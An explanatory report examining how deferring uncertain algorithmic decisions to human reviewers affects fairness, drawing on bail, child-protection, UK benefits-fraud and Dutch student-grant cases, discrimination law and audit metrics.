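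De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the staff's success partly to their access to the phone call and the family's original records, which still showed the missing history. The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, and new recruits might not do as well. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, professionals who were only warned that their model was biased followed that model as often as others followed a fair one.

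The fault is a favourable test of human review because the tool was wrong for lack of facts that the staff had in front of them. When a model has all the facts and still produces a wrong score, reviewers with the same file have less information to help them spot the error. The study also measures mistakes against the score that the tool should have shown, which is only a prediction.

De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that overrides worsened racial gaps. Among cases the tool should have labelled mandatory, the investigation rate rose for both Black and white children after the county introduced the tool, with a slightly larger rise for white children. The researchers did not report whether staff caught wrong scores equally often for Black and white families, which would be the most direct evidence of whether human correction is fair.

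### Systems that do pass cases on

The Allegheny tool also abstains when it has too little information about a family. It shows no score, and staff decide without one. This happened with 7.5% of reports in the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. These reports are the nearest thing to deferred cases in the child-protection records, but the researchers left them out of their analysis, so the paper gives no results for them by race. If the county has more data on Black families than on white families, or the reverse, the racial mix of these reports could differ from that of the rest.

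The Federal Housing Administration's mortgage scorecard is closer to deferral in the strict sense, because an underwriter decides every application it refers. To measure its effect on a group, an auditor would need to know what share of the group's applications the scorecard refers, what share of those the underwriters refuse, and how the approved loans turn out.

Medical triage systems can look more like deferral than they are. In the German breast-screening programme that the PRAIM study (2025) followed, software marks scans it is confident are normal and warns radiologists about suspicious ones they may have missed. Radiologists remain responsible for every scan, so this is closer to the flagging design that Sargeant and colleagues describe. Such a programme could find more cancers on average and still help some women less than others, such as those whose dense breast tissue makes scans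 harder to read. Checking for this would require the software's labels, the radiologists' decisions and later diagnoses for each group.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of these systems have the problem of selective labels, because the human decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. To compare the bail judges with the algorithm, Angelova and colleagues needed to know what would have happened if the judges had released the people they detained but the algorithm would have released. Assuming the best and then the worst about every detained defendant would only have shown that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

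They solved this by using differences between judges. Court schedules assign cases to judges more or less at random, so every judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Suppose three judges release 70%, 80% and 90% of defendants, and 11%, 12% and 13% of the people they release commit misconduct. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% gives 14%, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. Repeating this for only the defendants who score below a given cut-off gives the rate the algorithm would have achieved with that cut-off.

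The method depends on the random assignment and on the trend continuing beyond the most lenient judge. The second assumption was modest in this court, where some judges released over 95% of defendants. A lender could use the same method by randomly assigning deferred applications to loan officers, because a lenient officer's loans show how applicants refused by a strict officer might have repaid. But the method would have to work for each group separately. If even the most lenient officer approved only half of the deferred applicants from group B, the estimate for the other half would be mostly guesswork.

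Overridden cases differ from the rest. In the bail data, 29% of the defendants who went free against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, compared with 14% of those who went free in line with it. The lenient overrides involved people with the highest risk scores, so the higher rate does not show that the overrides were mistakes. An auditor who compared reviewed and unreviewed cases in a deferral system would face the same problem.

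In child-protection records, the decision to investigate can also affect the outcome used to judge it. Staff can only discover grounds to remove a child if someone investigates the family, so an investigation makes a prediction of removal more likely to seem right. If staff investigate Black families more readily, the records may exaggerate how often those investigations were necessary. The hotline staff could not correct such a pattern from experience because, as Rittenhouse and colleagues note, they did not learn what happened to the children after their decision.

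### When discretion narrowed the gap

Whether people made decisions fairer depends partly on what they are compared with:

| Setting | Racial gap compared with the algorithm alone | Racial gap compared with people before the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Bail in the mid-Atlantic city | Smaller for about a third of judges | No data from before the tool |
| Bail in Kentucky | Larger (9.3 points instead of 3.3) | Larger |
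| Child protection in Allegheny County | Smaller (7.1 points instead of 17.9) | Smaller by 0.7 to 3.3 points |

If the alternative to deferral is full automation, the relevant comparison is with the algorithm alone. If people now decide every case, the comparison with their decisions before they had the algorithm's advice matters more, and by that comparison the human contribution in Allegheny County looks much less impressive.

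People did best where they had relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and used them well. The Allegheny staff could hear the call and read the family's records, and the better bail judges paid attention to needs such as treatment for addiction. The weaker judges had the same reports but made worse decisions, so more information is not enough. Anyone running a deferral system would have to check the reviewers' results, ideally by group, before relying on those reviewers to correct the model.

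Racial gaps also depended on how evenly people used the advice. In Allegheny County, the gap fell mostly among high-risk reports, which staff had to investigate unless a supervisor approved otherwise. Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that racial gaps varied less from one staff member to another after the tool was introduced. Kentucky's judges could ignore the recommendations they received, and those with the most Black defendants did so more often. The two places differ in many other ways, so this comparison only suggests that requiring a supervisor's approval to depart from a default may spread a tool's benefits more evenly.

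A default helps only if the algorithm's advice is fair enough to follow. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates that a machine learning model for bail decisions in New York City would recommend release for white defendants 8 percentage points more often than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The model's training data did not include race. Judges who followed such a model closely would reproduce that gap, but judges with good independent information could narrow it by overruling the model.

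## How deferral can burden people and hide disparities

An error rate measures only whether the final decision is correct. If a lender takes three weeks and two rounds of documents to approve a creditworthy applicant, the approval counts as correct, just like one that took a second. A group that the model defers more often therefore faces more delay and paperwork, even if the reviewers never make a mistake. An audit that covers only the model's own decisions misses this burden, along with any mistakes the reviewers make.

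### What a review costs the person under review

Some reviews take an employee a few minutes and the applicant never hears about them, but others are investigations. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, describes a model that Amsterdam developed to select welfare applications for closer examination. Investigators could ask flagged applicants for bank statements, summon them to meetings and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean rejection. In a criminal court, a defendant may spend more nights in jail while waiting for a human decision.

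Deferral also exposes people to differences between reviewers. Suppose three loan officers would approve 50%, 70% and 90% of the same pile of applications. Their average is 70%, so a group's approval rate may look normal, but two applicants with identical files can get opposite answers depending on which officer reviews them. If the model defers 30% of one group and 10% of another, people in the first group are three times as likely to be exposed to this variation.

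### A benefits model that refers some groups more often

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published figures by group for a system in use. New claimants of Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance. A model scores each request for fraud risk and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who approves or refuses them. This differs from deferral because the model refers requests that look risky rather than ones it scores with low confidence, but the effect on the claimant is much the same.

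DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. It compares each group with a reference group, so a value of 2 means twice as likely. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Group (compared with) | Referral to an employee | Refusal once referred | Referral and refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
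| Aged 16 to 24 (35 to 44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 45 to 54 (35 to 44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55 to 65 (35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| People who reported an illness (people who did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

Non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to be reviewed, but reviewers refused about the same share of the people they reviewed in each group. Non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to be reviewed and still get the money.

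The burden fell more disproportionately on people aged 55 to 65. DWP gives only ratios, so this example uses invented starting figures. Suppose the model refers 20 of every 1,000 people aged 35 to 44 and reviewers refuse half of them, so 10 people get their advance after a review. By DWP's ratios, the model would refer 56 of every 1,000 people aged 55 to 65 and reviewers would refuse 29% of them. About 40 people would then get their advance after a review, four times as many as in the younger group.

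The wait was usually short, with a median delay of one day for requests that employees approved after a referral and none for requests that no fraud check had stopped. But up to half of the approved referrals may have been delayed longer than a day, and DWP does not break the delays down by group.

The nationality figures resemble the COMPAS dispute. Referrals seem to have been about equally reliable for both groups, but a legitimate claimant was much more likely to be referred if they were not a UK national. The reliability estimate depends on the employees who reviewed the referrals being right, because DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee refuses the advance. It has no separate measure of the employees' mistakes, so if they wrongly refused more non-UK nationals, the model would look more accurate for that group than it was.

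As a sensible precaution, DWP mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with the high-risk ones and doesn't tell employees which requests the model referred. The low-risk sample also helps it find fraud the model missed. DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", though it promised to retrain the model to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

DWP tested only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's equality questions. DWP does not treat nationality as a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it. According to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Amnesty International told a committee of MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

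The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in the UK, was more satisfied. IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that the watchdog closed its inquiry without further action after DWP showed it classified information and assured it that the model does not use nationality. That rules out the most direct cause of the gap, but a model can still produce such a gap from other facts that correlate with nationality, as happened in the Netherlands.

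### A disparity that grew after the algorithm

Dutch students who live away from their parents have been able to get a higher grant. From 2012 to 2023, DUO, the agency that pays it, used an algorithm to help find students who were really living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm as a simple set of rules that used only a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address. Staff then chose whom to investigate, based partly on the algorithm's score.

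Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) gives the official figures for each stage. The algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch descent. Staff then selected students with a migration background for home visits 6.2 times as often as other students. Even among students the algorithm had labelled low risk, staff selected those with a migration background 1.8 times as often as the rest.

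An audit of the algorithm alone would have found the factor of 2 and missed the factor of 6.2. Algorithm Audit analysed the whole process in *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education* and concluded that manual selection had reinforced the bias. The accountancy firm PwC also found that the way staff chose students had contributed, according to DutchNews.nl (2024). These findings don't prove that the staff were prejudiced. The Dutch statistics office pointed out that work instructions, such as an instruction to leave out student housing, could have had the same effect.

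Being selected for a check itself harmed students. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) describes unannounced visits in which inspectors could ask students to open cupboards and show them clothing and medication. If nobody was home, inspectors could question the neighbours. DUO only had to show that a student plausibly did not live at the registered address, and did not have to prove that the student lived with their parents.

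One student, Maureen, lived with her grandmother. Inspectors came five days before she left for an internship in Curaçao, when her suitcases were at her mother's house. DUO decided she did not live with her grandmother and reclaimed €3,500 without first letting her explain.

The agency's records could also make the selection look justified. If misuse were equally common in both groups and inspectors found it equally well, visiting one group 6.2 times as often would still produce 6.2 times as many recorded cases per student. Algorithm Audit attributes the higher number of recorded cases among students with a non-European background mainly to over-inspection. Holstege and colleagues studied 298,882 students but had true outcomes only for the 3,179 whom DUO had reviewed by hand, so nobody can calculate an error rate for the other 99%.

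None of this required bad intent, but *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) shows that a provider could deliberately lower a model's confidence in its predictions for a chosen group.

### An uncertainty threshold under the Equality Act

Sargeant and colleagues examine whether deferring uncertain cases could break the UK's Equality Act 2010. They analyse the design in which a human makes every decision and the system withholds uncertain predictions. Most of their reasoning also applies when the model decides the confident cases itself, though people whose cases are deferred may then face a longer delay.

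*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. With narrow exceptions, the law allows no justification for it. A rule that never mentions the characteristic can still be direct discrimination, but UK courts have generally required the rule's criterion to match the characteristic almost exactly, as pregnancy does with being female. A model's uncertainty depends on many things, including the quality of the data and how many similar people it includes. Sargeant and colleagues therefore think a neutral uncertainty threshold is unlikely to be direct discrimination, though they call the question open.

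*Indirect discrimination* is more likely. It occurs when a rule applies to everyone but puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, and the organisation cannot justify it. A claim over a lender's threshold would go through these steps:

- **The practice.** The claimant has to identify the rule. Here it is the instruction to withhold any prediction whose uncertainty exceeds the threshold.
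- **The particular disadvantage.** The claimant has to show that the rule affects their group worse. Sargeant and colleagues argue that a slower process with less consistent decisions is enough, even before anyone counts wrong refusals. The claim is stronger if the group's extra uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the lender could have fixed.
- **The legitimate aim.** The lender can answer that it wants to prevent wrong refusals based on unreliable predictions, which is a plausible aim.
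- **Proportionality.** The lender also has to show that the rule is an appropriate and reasonably necessary way to achieve the aim. The rule is appropriate only if human review actually reduces errors. It may not be necessary if a less discriminatory alternative would do.

The last step is the hardest for the lender because it requires error rates that few organisations measure. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that human review reliably reduces errors. They base this partly on findings by Angelova and colleagues, which they mistakenly cite as evidence about lenders when the findings are about bail judges.

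They list three alternatives that a lender should consider: recalibrating the model, using different thresholds for different groups, and showing the uncertain prediction with a warning. But in Grimbly's tests, recalibration did not raise coverage for the African languages. Thresholds that differ by race or sex could be direct discrimination, because they would treat people differently based on a protected characteristic.

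The Dutch case shows how an argument over alternatives can go. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*, the commission found that DUO had not looked hard enough for other methods, and suggested random checks or checking everyone. But when DUO switched to random checks in 2023, only 0.54% of them led it to withdraw a grant. The education ministry told Amnesty International that checks based on the risk profile seemed to be about ten times as effective. By those figures, random checks investigate about 185 students for each case found, and targeted checks about 19. Random checks spread the burden evenly but put many more honest students through an investigation. (DUO had also begun to let students send in more information after a visit, so the two figures are not fully comparable.)

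Sargeant and colleagues' case studies, on consumer credit and reoffending, are hypothetical and include no figures from a real lender or court, so the disadvantage to protected groups is a prediction based on other research. A real claim would need evidence about the particular system. DWP's figures are the sort of evidence a claimant could use, and Counsel, a British legal magazine, suggests that claimants could in principle challenge the profiling that selects them for review.

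A Dutch court has accepted that unfair selection can invalidate a later human decision. In October 2024, it annulled DUO's withdrawal of a student's grant because DUO had selected the student with a discriminatory risk profile.

British public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems before anyone sues. In a case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased. The ruling did not require proof that the software was biased. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

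### Showing the prediction with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the third alternative, *selective friction*, which puts a yellow flag on uncertain predictions. Everyone goes through the same process and the reviewer loses no information, so a court is more likely to find the design proportionate.

They concede that nobody knows whether flagging predictions leads to better decisions. They worry most that reviewers may overrule flagged predictions that favour the applicant, and do so more often for one group, which would harm the people the flags were meant to protect.

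The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried something similar in 2016. It allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing only if each report came with written warnings, including a warning that some studies had questioned how COMPAS classified minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical, because judges have little ability to evaluate the tool and the scores may still anchor their thinking.

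The experiments with people give some reason to share their doubts. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, participants did slightly worse when they saw both the deferral message and the model's prediction than when they saw only the message. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, a warning about discrimination made no visible difference to how often people followed the model. Neither experiment tested a yellow flag on loan files, but a lender should not assume that the legally safer design is also more accurate.

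### European rules on human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, with three exceptions. Deferring some cases to humans does not exempt a system from this rule. If a model rejects some loan applications and passes others to an officer, its rejections are still solely automated.

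Involving a person in every case may not take a process outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 could therefore still apply when a loan officer always follows the model.

The UK has moved away from this approach. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make solely automated decisions, unless the decisions use especially sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, contest the result and get human intervention. These safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Sargeant and colleagues point out that this gives a firm a reason to add a reviewer who does very little, and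 that a biased reviewer could then expose the firm to a claim under the Equality Act.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which include freedom from discrimination.

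Article 14 does not require systems to pass uncertain cases to a person, or reviewers to be equally accurate for every group. The duties for high-risk systems also do not apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and public benefits, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Amnesty International also thinks it is unclear whether an algorithm as simple as DUO's would count as AI under the Act.

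The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be a way to avoid responsibility for them. The paper, which does not offer legal interpretation, lists several mistaken assumptions, including one that is central to deferral, that a system will hand over unusual cases. A system may not recognise that a case is unusual, and even if it does, it may have no way to pass the case on. The people in charge may also lack the knowledge or authority to overrule the system.

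### What a good review can offer

*Better Together?* by Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), which is unrelated to the child-protection study of the same name, connects human oversight to fairness in two ways besides accuracy. A person can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot, and can respond to someone's circumstances. Their example is a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and extends a deadline.

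This is a strong argument for a review in which the person is heard and given reasons, and someone has to defend the result. Maureen's review had none of this before the decision. She could have told DUO where her suitcases were if it had asked, and no improvement to the algorithm's three inputs would have supplied that fact.

The standard of proof can also change the result when the evidence is the same. Another student, Mohammed, challenged both the loss of his grant and a fine. He had never met the inspectors, and DUO's evidence was that three neighbours had not seen "a student" at his address. The court upheld the loss of the grant, because DUO only had to show that its version was plausible. The court cancelled the fine, because DUO could punish him only if it demonstrated that he did not live there.

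Appeals corrected some of DUO's mistakes. DUO lost one in four of the court cases that students brought, and Algorithm Audit found no bias in the appeal procedure itself. But students had to appeal within six weeks. One student who missed the deadline could not get an obvious error corrected, even though her parents lived in a different city from the one where she studied. If a group faces more reviews, its members also need to win more appeals to end up in the same position as everyone else.

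A lender or agency could offer these benefits without tying them to the model's uncertainty. Under ordinary deferral, a person whom the model confidently but wrongly refuses gets no human review. A right to request one would help that person, as long as it is easy to use.

### The figures an audit would need

In a constructed example, 1,000 creditworthy people from each of two groups apply for loans. The model's own decisions are immediate, while a human review takes ten days on average. Any refusal is an error, because all the applicants are creditworthy.

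| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral rate | 10% | 40% |
| Waiting time, median for all applicants | 0 days | 0 days |
| Waiting time, average for all applicants | 1 day | 4 days |
| Error rate on retained cases | 5% | 5% |
| Error rate on deferred cases | 10% | 30% |
| Whole-system error rate | 5.5% | 15% |

An auditor who checked the model's own decisions would find a 5% error rate in both groups and pass the system. Checking the median wait too would not change that result, because most people in each group never wait. Yet creditworthy people in group B are four times as likely to face a review and nearly three times as likely to end up without a loan.

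The lender can get deferral rates and waiting times from its own logs, and should report the longest waits as well as the average. It also has to count people who withdraw. If half of group B's deferred applicants withdrew after a week and the lender dropped them from its figures, the average wait could fall even though the process had become worse for them.

Measuring errors on cases the AI decides itself requires human review of a random sample, like the low-risk requests that DWP sends to its employees. For deferred cases, measuring errors requires evidence other than the reviewer's decision, such as a second opinion from someone who has not seen that decision or, for approved loans, the repayment record. False positives and false negatives need separate figures.

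Measuring these disparities requires knowing who belongs to which group. DUO did not record students' origins, so the Dutch statistics office had to supply totals for each group. For cases where such totals are unavailable, Holstege and colleagues offer a tool that sorts people into clusters by how differently an algorithm treats them. For 2014, the tool produced a cluster in which DUO's algorithm had labelled 50% of students high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. An estimated 41% of the students in that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others. The researchers applied the tool only to the algorithm's labels, so an auditor would have to run it on the staff's choices as well to find the larger disparity in home visits.
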